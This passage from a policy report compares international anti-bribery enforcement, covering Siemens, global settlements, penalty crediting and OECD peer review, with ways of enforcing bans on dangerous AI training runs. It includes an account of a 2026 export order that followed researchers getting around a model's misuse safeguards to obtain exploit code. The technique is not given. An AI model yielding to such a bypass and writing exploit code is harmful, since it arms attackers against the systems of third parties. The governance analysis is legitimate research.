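This rule depends on who the customer is. A Chinese company needs permission to rent a big cluster even for weather forecasting, while a French or Emirati company can rent the same cluster without permission to train a dangerous model. Congress or BIS would have to write a different rule to restrict the training itself. A developer could avoid that rule too by using chips designed and made without American technology, though few such chips can compete with Nvidia's.

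### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export law to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, and their report reached the government.

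*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

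Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time in a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company, without prior public consultation, that it needs a licence for a transaction that would not otherwise require one. Commerce had sent such letters to chip exporters before, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

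Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office would have lost access unless they were a permanent resident.

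Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world, including American users, whom the order did not mention. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country a user is in, but it doesn't reveal the person's citizenship. Many people also use the models through other companies' software, so Anthropic may not know who they are. Mistakes could also bring severe penalties, since a wilful violation of export law can carry up to 20 years in prison.

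The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

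Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, share information about misuse and set aside computing power for government testing. It did not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the order. Still, the outcome resembles a bribery settlement in that no judge decided whether the government had jurisdiction.

### Whether using a model is an export

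Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Commerce cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows it to send "is informed" letters when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

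The biggest doubt is about the word "export". A user of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that American rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the foreigner actually receives it, as when an engineer hands over source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. By that reasoning, an ordinary user of Fable 5 receives none of Anthropic's technology.

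Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that there is no reason to treat AI models more strictly than software.

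Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the answer depends on what Commerce meant to control. Control over the weights would be easiest to defend, but it would affect only employees who handle them. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. Most answers are not, so a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

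The military-intelligence provision was also a poor fit for the order. It concerns particular countries, but the order also covered people elsewhere, such as a dentist in Norway. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce did not identify the controlled goods or technology that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of "technology" depends on this. Anthropic might have had another defence, because the regulations exempt some widely available software.

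Sanctions law is the obvious alternative, and it can apply to remote access, since American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But Congress has barred the President from using that law to block "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers might qualify.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product that depended on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Commerce could therefore make the same claim of authority against another company, which would have no ruling to rely on.

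The order also raised a question of fairness. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, and in August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in that separate dispute. Just Security noted that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which is some evidence against unequal treatment. A foreign government deciding whether to help enforce an American AI rule would want to know that the rule applied equally to everyone.

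### What the order did not stop

The order governed who could use two finished models. It didn't require Anthropic to delete them, stop training new ones or close a data centre. American employees could have kept developing a successor throughout June. Losing foreign colleagues might have slowed them, and Rozenshtein warned that the order could keep out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

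The order also did not test whether the United States could control a developer abroad. Anthropic is an American company with its leadership, staff and bank accounts in the United States, so it had strong reasons to obey. A foreign laboratory that received the same order could ignore it if it didn't need anything American. Commerce would also have a weaker legal claim, because a model developed abroad may not contain enough American technology for export law to cover it.

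The episode does show how quickly an order can take effect. A bribery investigation usually takes years, but a single letter took a model away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would need to act about that fast. But it would need clearer legal authority, and it would have to direct the order at the training or at the data centre's supply of chips.

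### Three invented developers

The developers below are illustrative examples. Each wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, which the United States and the EU want to prevent. "In force" marks laws that exist now, and "new law" marks rules that a legislature would have to pass.

| Hook | US-listed company training in Abu Dhabi | Private Singapore company selling only to Europe | State-backed Chinese laboratory with domestic chips and open weights |
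|---|---|---|---|
| Stock listing | In force: fraud rules if it misleads investors. New law: training limit for issuers | None | None |
| Sales | In force: EU AI Act if it sells in Europe | In force: EU AI Act. New law: no market access after forbidden training | In force: EU AI Act may apply, but fines would be hard to collect |
| Staff and investors | New law: ban on work by Americans | New law: ban on work by Americans or Europeans | In force: limits on American investment |
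| Chips | In force: licence to send advanced chips to the Gulf. New law: limits on training as a licence condition | In force: licence to send advanced chips to Singapore. New law: same condition | In force: controls on American technology for making chips |
| Best way to escape | Leave the exchange and use chips already installed | Find customers outside Europe | Carry on as before |

The company in Abu Dhabi is the easiest for the United States to reach, even if it is registered in the Cayman Islands. It needs American investors and chips, and the November rule restored the licence requirement for the Gulf states. If Congress set a training limit for issuers, the company could leave the exchange but would remain liable for training runs it had already completed. However, if the Emirati government refused to help, American officials could cut off future chips but could not switch off those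 already in Abu Dhabi.

Europe has most of the power over the Singapore company. A fine of 3 percent of revenue might not deter it, but an order to withdraw its model would end its income. The Commission can currently use that power only for models the company offers in Europe, so the company could comply with the AI Act on those models and still carry out the dangerous run for its own research. A rule that made access to the European market depend on all of the company's training would give it a strong reason not to do the run, unless it could replace its European customers with Asian ones. The United States could also attach conditions to the company's next purchase of chips.

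The Chinese laboratory has no shareholders to mislead or customers to lose. The AI Act might apply when it publishes its weights for Europeans to download, since the Act's exemptions for open models don't fully cover the riskiest ones. The laboratory could respond that it was not acting commercially, or not respond at all. American export rules may reach even the laboratory's Chinese-made chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break these rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. But the rules would have little effect on a laboratory whose government approves of the work and will not hand anyone over.

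Foreign governments could still make the laboratory's work slower and more expensive. China's chip factories have relied on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and controls on those machines limit how many chips the laboratory can get. Its researchers may also want to travel or work abroad. Once the weights are public, though, other governments can pursue only the companies that host or sell the model in their own countries.

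## Detecting violations and prosecuting them jointly

A country can have clear jurisdiction over a crime abroad and never learn that it happened. Bribes are hard to detect because the company and the official both profit from them, so neither has a reason to complain. Prosecutors rely on tips from insiders, on foreign police and, to a surprising extent, on confessions by the companies themselves. Since about 2016, American prosecutors have also shared the biggest cases, and the fines, with other governments. A country that banned a kind of AI training would need similar help to discover a forbidden training run and to get evidence from the place where it happened.

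### How investigators uncovered bribery at Siemens

In November 2006 German investigators raided offices of the engineering group Siemens and the homes of employees around Munich. Siemens had listed its shares in New York in 2001, so the FCPA covered it. Shortly after the raids, the company told the Department of Justice and the SEC that it might have broken American law in several countries. Stanford's *Investigation into Siemens' Activities in Multiple Countries* also records a whistleblower and help from German, Greek, Italian and Swiss authorities.

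Siemens then paid for much of the investigation. The Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum* describes how the company's audit committee hired an American law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, which brought in accountants, translators and computer experts. They reported frequently to prosecutors. Willkie's *Siemens Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges* (2008) notes that prosecutors praised the company's amnesty and leniency programmes, which encouraged employees to talk. According to Mondaq (2008), collecting and reviewing documents alone cost more than $100 million.

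The investigators found that Siemens had made about $805 million in payments between 2001 and 2007 that it intended, at least partly, as bribes. They also learned that some managers had hidden who authorised payments by signing the approval forms on removable sticky notes.

A suspected company that runs its own investigation can leave things out. Prosecutors accept this risk because they could not themselves search a company with 400,000 employees in 191 countries. They can still question witnesses, compare the company's account with evidence from foreign police, and withdraw their leniency if they catch it hiding something.

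In return, Siemens paid a much smaller fine than American sentencing guidelines called for. The guidelines start from the size of the offence, which the two sides put at $843.5 million by adding the bribes to $38 million in profits from corrupt Iraqi contracts. They then multiply that figure by a range reflecting the company's guilt, in this case 1.6 to 3.2, which gave a fine of between $1.35 billion and $2.7 billion. Siemens and its subsidiaries paid $450 million, a third of the minimum. The memorandum's reasons for the lower fine include Siemens's payments to other authorities as well as its cooperation, so the value of cooperation alone is impossible to work out.

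Siemens also gave up $350 million in profits to the SEC, which brought the American total to $800 million. The Department of Justice's *Siemens AG and Three Subsidiaries Plead Guilty* (2008) lists two German settlements, of €201 million and €395 million, which come to about $856 million at its exchange rates, though accounts of the case usually give the German total as $800 million too.

### Rewards for companies that confess

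Siemens confessed only after the raids. American prosecutors want companies to come forward earlier, so they reduce the penalty for those that report themselves. Brewster describes a policy that raised the basic reduction from 50 to 75 percent. Under that policy, a company could avoid prosecution if it reported the bribe immediately, had an effective compliance programme and cooperated to an extraordinary degree.

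An offer of leniency for confessing works only if the company thinks it may get caught anyway. If it would pay $100 million if caught and $50 million if it confesses, confessing is cheaper on average only when the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. For a well-hidden bribe, the chance may be much lower. The company may also care about its reputation or losing government contracts, but leniency is most attractive when a police raid or an unhappy employee makes discovery likely.

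Advertised discounts can mislead because prosecutors may apply them to different starting points. The Swiss engineering group ABB and the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht both got 25 percent off. The Department of Justice's *ABB Agrees to Pay Over $315 Million* says that prosecutors started three-quarters of the way up ABB's guideline range, and lists two earlier bribery cases against ABB companies among the relevant factors. For Odebrecht, they started at the bottom of the range, according to the department's *Odebrecht and Braskem Plead Guilty*. If both ranges were $100 million to $200 million, ABB's penalty would be $131 million and Odebrecht's would be $75 million.

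Yet ABB, unlike Odebrecht, had meant to report itself. Odebrecht had also run a secret department for paying bribes, with its own computer system and code names. A company that compares the two cases might doubt how much it would gain by confessing early.

### Rewards for insiders

Prosecutors can make discovery more likely by paying people to report bribes. Under a 2010 US law, the SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a case if the penalties exceed $1 million. Foreigners qualify, and informants can stay anonymous by working through a lawyer. In 2023 the SEC paid one person $279 million.

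The rewards also affect companies where nobody has talked yet. If ten employees know about a bribe and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 10 percent, the total rises to about 65 percent, and the company in the earlier example would then save money by confessing first. These percentages are invented, and real employees influence one another, but a bribe that many people know about is clearly harder to hide when any of them can be paid for reporting it.

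### Getting evidence out of another country

After a tip, prosecutors may need documents that are held abroad. To get them through mutual legal assistance, they send a request to a designated authority in the other country. Officials there check that it satisfies the treaty and their own law, then ask a local prosecutor or court to obtain the evidence. This can take months or years. The Department of Justice said the Anti-Bribery Convention's provisions on mutual legal assistance made its cooperation with Munich possible.

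Brewster finds that formal requests alone often produce less than prosecutors hoped. Prosecutors who know and trust one another can agree informally on whom to question and what to ask for, and send the formal request once they know it will succeed.

A cooperative company can save prosecutors much of this trouble by handing over its own files. When BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company in Oklahoma, reported bribes in Latin America, it also made foreign employees available for interviews, according to the Department of Justice's *Bizjet International Sales and Support Inc., Resolves Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Investigation*. Prosecutors could not have compelled most foreigners abroad to attend.

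National laws can close this route. Mondaq reported that privacy rules at times delayed the transfer of Siemens documents to American agencies. Some countries go further with blocking statutes, which restrict the export of evidence for foreign proceedings. France makes it an offence to send commercial or technical documents abroad for such proceedings except through treaty channels. Switzerland forbids gathering evidence on its soil for a foreign authority without permission. A 2018 Chinese law bars anyone in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without government approval.

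A blocking statute may force a company to choose which country's law to break. It may also give the company a welcome excuse to withhold information. These statutes matter especially for AI because a government that favours a project can use them to stop the developer from confessing in full, even if the developer wants to.

### From American prosecutions to global settlements

For about fifteen years after the Convention took effect, the United States brought most of the important cases alone. Brewster cites research by Elizabeth Acorn and Michael Allen showing that only ten of 34 other members completed any enforcement action in the first decade. The Siemens case was an exception because Germany acted first. The American case against the British arms company BAE also involved two governments, but Britain had closed its original investigation.

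When several governments did act, they often did so one after another. The best-known example is the KBR and Halliburton case, which concerned a $6 billion gas project on Bonny Island, Nigeria. After the American settlements, Nigeria prosecuted several members of the consortium that built the project. KBR's payment in Nigeria added only 6 percent to what it owed in the United States. But a company negotiating with American authorities could not know how many other governments would follow, or what they would ask for.

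Global settlements deal with this problem by having the United States and at least one other government resolve the same case through linked agreements, usually without a trial. The governments share evidence, negotiate the company's reforms and divide the money. American prosecutors began doing this regularly in 2016 and made it official policy in 2018, during the first Trump administration. Under the policy, they were to coordinate with foreign authorities and avoid duplicating penalties.

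Brewster ranked FCPA cases by the size of the American penalty before any credits for payments in other countries. Eight of the ten largest, including the top five, were global settlements, and nine involved foreign companies. A law firm's briefing counted foreign companies in only six of the ten largest fines. Ranking penalties before credits may explain part of the difference, because it moves up cases such as Odebrecht, where the United States kept little of the penalty.

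The table uses Brewster's figures to show how governments divided the money in five cases.

| Company | American penalty before credits | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 2008 | $800 million | United States $800 million, Germany about $800 million, no formal crediting |
| Odebrecht, 2016 | $2.6 billion | Brazil 80 percent, Switzerland and the United States 10 percent each |
| Keppel, 2017 | $422 million | Brazil 50 percent, Singapore and the United States 25 percent each |
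| Société Générale, 2018 | $585 million | France and the United States half each |
| Goldman Sachs, 2020 | $3.9 billion | United States $1.95 billion, Malaysia $606 million, Hong Kong $350 million, United Kingdom $126 million, Singapore $122 million |

Odebrecht originally agreed that $4.5 billion was the right fine, but said it could pay only $2.6 billion. The United States' agreed 10% share of that would be $260 million. Brewster's table lists only $93 million for the United States, so it apparently received less than agreed.

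Goldman Sachs, an American investment bank, admitted paying more than $1 billion in bribes to officials in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi to win business from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. American authorities estimated that the wider scheme cost Malaysia $4.5 billion. The settlement gave Malaysia a share of the penalty without a long court case against a powerful bank. Goldman and Malaysia later went to arbitration over how much the bank still owed, which suggests that it was more willing to argue with Malaysia than with the United States.

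According to Brewster, foreign governments joined these settlements mainly to protect their own companies. France is the clearest example. In 2014 the engineering group Alstom agreed to pay the United States $772 million, just as it was selling much of its business to its American rival General Electric. French politicians accused Washington of using criminal law to help an American company. A parliamentary inquiry did not find that the prosecutors had acted in bad faith.

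France then passed a law that lets its prosecutors settle corruption cases quickly, as American prosecutors do. French companies supported it because they preferred a tougher law at home to a prosecution in the United States. In the first joint case, against the bank Société Générale, France received half of the settlement money and supervised the bank's reforms. Britain, Canada, Brazil and Singapore have adopted similar procedures.

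Countries whose officials took the bribes have benefited less. Odebrecht and its subsidiary Braskem bribed officials in about a dozen countries, but Brazil was the only one of those countries included in the settlement. American prosecutors are reluctant to include a government if its leaders are implicated, since the money could go back to the people who took the bribes. Some countries also have no procedure for settling quickly.

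### How crediting works

Crediting is the means by which governments divide the money. The Department of Justice first decides what the whole offence deserves, then subtracts some or all of what the company pays other authorities for the same conduct. ABB's settlement over bribes in South Africa in 2022 is a good example. The penalty was $315 million. The Department credited $157.5 million for South Africa, $11 million for Switzerland, $11 million for Germany and $63 million for a fine that ABB paid the SEC:

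315 − 157.5 − 11 − 11 − 63 = 72.5

The Department therefore kept $72.5 million, or 23 percent, and South Africa received more than twice as much. The SEC's full fine was $75 million. ABB's penalties, excluding the profits it had to give up, came to $327 million and would have been $569.5 million without the credits.

Crediting makes a company more willing to confess. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which expects a $100 million American penalty, also faces a $25 million fine in a second country. The second country offers no discount for confessing, and if either country learns of the bribe, both do. With a 50 percent American discount and no crediting, the company pays $75 million if it confesses and $125 million if it gets caught. Confessing therefore costs less on average if the chance of discovery is above 75/125, or 60 percent. With crediting, the company pays $50 million or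 $100 million, so the threshold falls to 50 percent.

| American discount for confessing | Chance of discovery above which confession is cheaper, without crediting | With crediting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 50 percent |
| 75 percent | 40 percent | 25 percent |

Crediting helps because a foreign fine with no discount for confessing weakens the American reward for doing so. But it also makes bribery cheaper for companies that get caught. Whether crediting deters more bribes overall depends on how many additional cases it brings to light.

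Foreign governments have a more obvious reason to like crediting, since a government that helps with the investigation receives money that would otherwise go to the US Treasury. The company doesn't mind because its total bill stays the same. American prosecutors gain evidence and still announce the full penalty. In the case against Keppel, a Singaporean shipbuilder that paid bribes in Brazil, the Department announced a $422 million penalty and collected a quarter of it.

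The United States limits the credits in two ways. It credits only penalties imposed by authorities it has been working with, so Odebrecht got no American credit for penalties that other countries imposed later. It may also set a maximum. The Department agreed to credit the mining and trading company Glencore for up to $136 million in British penalties, but Britain then imposed more than $400 million. Goldman Sachs received credit for only $100 million of its payment to Hong Kong.

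When governments settle with a company years apart, the company may have to resolve the overlap between the settlements itself. In October 2026 Koenig & Bauer Banknote Solutions, a Swiss maker of banknote-printing machinery, agreed to pay Brazil 69 million reais over payments to officials between 2008 and 2011. In 2017 it had settled with Switzerland over related conduct. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the company now wants part of its Swiss payment back.

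### Why the United States does not defer to lenient settlements

Sharing a penalty is different from letting another country set it. If the United States dropped a case whenever another government had settled, companies would confess to whichever government asked for the least. A company facing potential fines of $100 million in one country, $40 million in another and $5 million in a third would try to settle in the third first. Governments that wanted to protect their exporters could then offer them cheap settlements.

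American officials have therefore insisted that companies covered by the FCPA report to them first, or to them and others at the same time. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general who issued the crediting policy, warned that the Justice Department would "not look kindly" on a company that came to it only after obtaining leniency elsewhere. Crediting also preserves the full penalty. If American authorities set the penalty at $100 million and a lenient government collects $5 million, the company still owes the United States $95 million.

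The 2020 case against the aircraft maker Airbus shows how far prosecutors took this. Airbus was European, had no American listing and had reported its bribes to France, Britain and the United States. The United States joined the case even though France and Britain were ready to act. It did so partly on the basis of false statements that Airbus had made under American arms export law, and it kept about 15 percent of the penalty it imposed. Brewster thinks the United States could have stepped back but may not have wanted to set a precedent.

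Competition law offers another approach. Under agreements from 1991 and 1998, the United States and the European Community can ask each other to act against anticompetitive conduct on the other's territory, and the one that asks will usually hold off on its own enforcement. This requires confidence that the other side will enforce its law, which American prosecutors never had for bribery because most governments had brought so few cases. Brewster expects the American guidelines of June 2025 to make global settlements rarer.

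### Arresting individuals years later

Executives can stay abroad and hope that prosecutors lose interest, even if their company settles in a year or two. The BizJet case suggests that staying abroad is risky. BizJet, a subsidiary of the German group Lufthansa Technik, settled in 2012 for $11.8 million. The Department of Justice's *Four Former Executives of Lufthansa Subsidiary BizJet Charged with Foreign Bribery* describes charges against the former chief executive, Bernd Kowalewski, the sales manager, Jald Jensen, and two others for bribes in Mexico, Brazil and Panama.

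Two of the four pleaded guilty early. Kowalewski did not cooperate, and Dutch police arrested him in Amsterdam in March 2014, as Law360's *BizJet and the Long Arm of the FCPA* (2014) recounts. Jensen was at large until May 2026, when Interpol and Panama's border police found him in Panama. He was in US custody by September and pleaded guilty in October, fourteen years after his employer settled. MLex's *Former BizJet sales manager pleads guilty in US bribery case* says the scheme involved money laundering as well as bribery.

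Panama had its own reasons to cooperate. BizJet had bribed officials of Panama's aviation authority, and the country had already helped American investigators before the 2012 settlement. A country that had invited an AI developer in would probably not treat the developer's staff this way. Still, the risk of arrest elsewhere could last many years. Law360's *Ex-Bank Chief Admits Role In Odebrecht Tax Evasion Plot* reports a similar delay in the Odebrecht case. The former head of an Austrian bank, accused of helping to hide $170 million, pleaded guilty in Brooklyn in 2026, ten years after Odebrecht did.

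### What would reveal a forbidden training run

A large training run leaves more physical traces than a bribe because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a team of specialists, often for months. No country has a system for using these traces to enforce a training ban abroad, so the table describes a hypothetical one for a case where country A bans a run in country B, whose government refuses to help.

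| Evidence | What it can show | Whether A can get it without B's help |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and export licences | How many advanced chips went to B | Yes, from sellers in friendly countries, but not for smuggled or locally made chips |
| Electricity use | The approximate size of a data centre | Partly, since satellite images show power lines and cooling equipment |
| Cloud bills and usage logs | How much computing a customer did, and probably what kind | Yes, if A or an ally has power over the cloud company |
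| Staff | The purpose of the run and who ordered it | Yes, if someone is willing to talk |
| Inspections | Almost everything, if inspectors can see the code and logs | No |

Cloud records are the most useful of these for proving that a run crossed a limit on training compute. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could work out from data they already collect whether a job is a large training run and how much computing it used. The calculation is simple. Imagine a bill for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that:

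10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

Even without knowing the run's efficiency, investigators could say it used no more than 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. The bill would not show what data went into the model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues say a cloud company can't currently check such details without access to the customer's code and data. They hope that future "confidential computing" services will let customers prove these details without revealing anything else.

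Country A may be able to get these records even if B objects. The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand customer data from cloud companies under American jurisdiction, even when the data is stored abroad. The law has a wide reach because American companies dominate the cloud market in Europe and elsewhere. B could respond with a blocking statute, or require developers to use a local cloud company. Under a 2023 executive order, the United States had also begun to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

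A developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud company to keep records on it. Heim and colleagues would put the same duties on its internal computing division, but prosecutors would then depend on the suspect's own accounts, as they did with Siemens. They could check those accounts against chip sales. If a developer had bought 50,000 chips and reported work on only 20,000, it would have to explain how it was using the other 30,000.

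Electricity use is a less precise clue. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from a power company. But the 1,600 chips that could reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within a week would draw only about 2.2 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. Power use also doesn't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

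People are the best source on what the run was for. Few people can lead frontier training. A note to the earlier version of that treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. If several of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city, other researchers would notice.

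If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of the same earlier version, would have an international agency interview people who had done restricted research, keep track of their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The interviews and auditors resemble the four years of supervision by an independent monitor that Siemens accepted after pleading guilty. Tracking the movements of researchers whom nobody suspects of a crime is much more intrusive, and courts in many democracies would probably object. The agency would also be least effective where it mattered most, in countries that had not signed, because their governments would not let it question anyone.

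### Paying informants from fines on AI developers

Some laws already protect AI employees who report dangers. California's SB 53, for instance, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for doing so. But it doesn't pay them, and someone who exposes a secret project may never work in the field again.

Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global*, a proposal on an advocacy website, would use "fine-insured bounties" to offer informants very large rewards: whoever reports forbidden AI work would receive the fine. Developers would carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check on them and charge risky ones more. The proposal's first choice is a global treaty, followed by a coalition of countries and then the United States acting alone. If the United States acted alone, the fines would apply to foreigners who do business with Americans, wherever the offence took place. The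 proposal cites the FCPA as a precedent.

One strength of the idea is that a training run needs many people, any of whom could earn more by exposing the run than by finishing it. The reward would also reach staff in B whom A's police could never question. Unlike an inspector, an engineer on the project already knows what the model is for.

An informant promised a share of a fine is paid only if someone can collect the fine. Suppose an engineer would lose an estimated $10 million in future earnings by talking. A 10 percent share of a $300 million fine is $30 million, but if the chance of collecting the fine is only 25 percent, the reward is worth $7.5 million on average, less than the engineer would lose. Paying out the entire fine would solve this case, but the reward would still be zero if the developer kept no money in any country willing to seize it, and prosecutors most need information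 about developers like that.

Insurance fills the gap only for developers that buy it. A company planning to break the law in B has no reason to buy it, and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes. The proposal relies on market pressure and does not explain how to make an unwilling foreign laboratory take out a policy.

Large bounties could also reward the wrong behaviour. If the fine grows with the size of the run, an informant earns more by waiting until the run is finished. An informant could also encourage colleagues to cross the limit, or fabricate evidence against a rival laboratory. The SEC reduces some of these problems by deciding each award itself and lowering it for people who delayed or took part in the offence. An AI programme would need similar rules.

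A government could pay informants from a public fund, whether or not it collected the fine, and pay most for reports that arrive before a run ends. Informants in B would also need visas for themselves and their families, because B might prosecute them for revealing state secrets. The rewards could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year if many reports proved true, but that is little compared with the price of the data centres. Nobody has tested bounties for AI, and the SEC has used them against companies it could collect from.

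### When the host government wants the project

Bribery prosecutors could often offer the host country an incentive to cooperate. South Africa, for example, had suffered from corruption at its electricity company and received $157.5 million for helping with the ABB case. But a government that has invited an AI developer in does not see itself as a victim. Half of a $300 million fine would not persuade it to help prosecute the developer if the project brought a data centre worth several billion dollars and perhaps a military advantage. It would also have no reason to answer requests for mutual legal assistance.

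Fear of a foreign prosecution might give a country more reason to cooperate than a share of the fine would. France changed its law because American prosecutors were already punishing French companies and it wanted some control over the result, not because it wanted money from the United States. Country B might likewise agree to a joint investigation if A could otherwise cut the developer off from its customers or its next shipment of chips. B would still argue for mild terms, so A would have to keep its own penalty as a minimum, as the United States does. If A had no such power over the developer, B could refuse to talk.

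Whether discounts persuade a developer to confess depends more on its ties to A than on B's attitude. A developer with investors, offices and staff in A has a lot to gain from leniency, even if B would rather it kept quiet. The terms would have to differ from those for bribery because a company has usually paid a bribe by the time it reports it, so a few more months make little difference, whereas a developer could finish training a model in that time. For example, A could promise not to prosecute a developer that stops a run and hands over all copies of the half-trained model, halve the fine for one that confesses after finishing but before releasing anything, and give no discount after release.

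Crediting could also bring in countries other than B. The cloud company might have its headquarters in Ireland, the chip seller might be in Taiwan and the developer's bank in Singapore. None of these countries would lose a project of its own if the developer had to stop. Each could supply records in return for a share of the penalty, and together those records might prove most of the case without any documents from B.

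## Peer review of governments that signed

Joint prosecutions work only if more than one government is willing to prosecute. The Anti-Bribery Convention relies on reviews by the Working Group on Bribery to press reluctant governments. Transparency International has called this system the "gold standard" of monitoring. It is unusual because it examines whether a country prosecutes anyone as well as whether it has passed a law.

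### How a review works

The OECD (2023), in its *Phase 4 Monitoring Guide*, allows 39 weeks for a review, from the first letter to the final debate:

1. In the first week, OECD staff ask the other members about their experience with the country, including how well it cooperates with foreign investigators.
2. In week 6 the country receives a standard questionnaire and some questions written specially for it. It has eight weeks to answer.
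3. In week 20 the examiners visit for two to four days. They come from two other member countries, which normally send two experts each, and OECD staff join them. They question prosecutors, ministries, judges and members of parliament, and also hear from companies and campaign groups.
4. Over the next four months, OECD staff draft a report, the examiners revise it, and the country gets three weeks to correct mistakes.
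5. In week 39 all the members debate the draft in Paris and go through it three times. They adopt it by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can put its objections in the report but can't block it.
6. The OECD publishes the report. Within two months the country must publish the summary and recommendations in its own language.
7. Two years later the country reports on what it has done, and the members grade each recommendation as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented.

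Even the United States, the strictest enforcer, received nine recommendations in 2020. Two years later, the OECD (2022) follow-up found that it had implemented five fully, three partially and one not at all.

Government officials are allowed to sit in on the visit's meetings with companies and campaign groups, but not to intervene. This is a weakness, because a lawyer who depends on a ministry's goodwill may say less when someone from that ministry is listening.

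Each country goes through several rounds of review, which the OECD calls phases. The table follows the OECD (2024) description of them.

| Phase | What the examiners test | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the wording of the country's law meets the Convention's standard | None |
| 2 | Whether the country has the institutions to apply the law, and applies it | About a week |
| 3 | Progress on the weaknesses found in Phase 2, and enforcement results | About three days |
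| 4 | Enforcement results, unfinished recommendations and problems particular to the country | Two to four days |

### When a country ignores its recommendations

A government that does not carry out important recommendations faces more paperwork and embarrassment. The Working Group can make it report at every meeting, write to its ministers, invite its ambassador to explain, or send a delegation to see senior officials. It can also repeat the whole evaluation, which takes up the time of officials in several ministries.

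The measure closest to an economic penalty is a public warning that a country's companies may deserve extra scrutiny. Banks and business partners could then ask its exporters for more proof that they don't pay bribes. The Working Group must first warn the country confidentially. It can also refuse to let a country move on to the next phase, and the OECD then lists that country as "non-complying".

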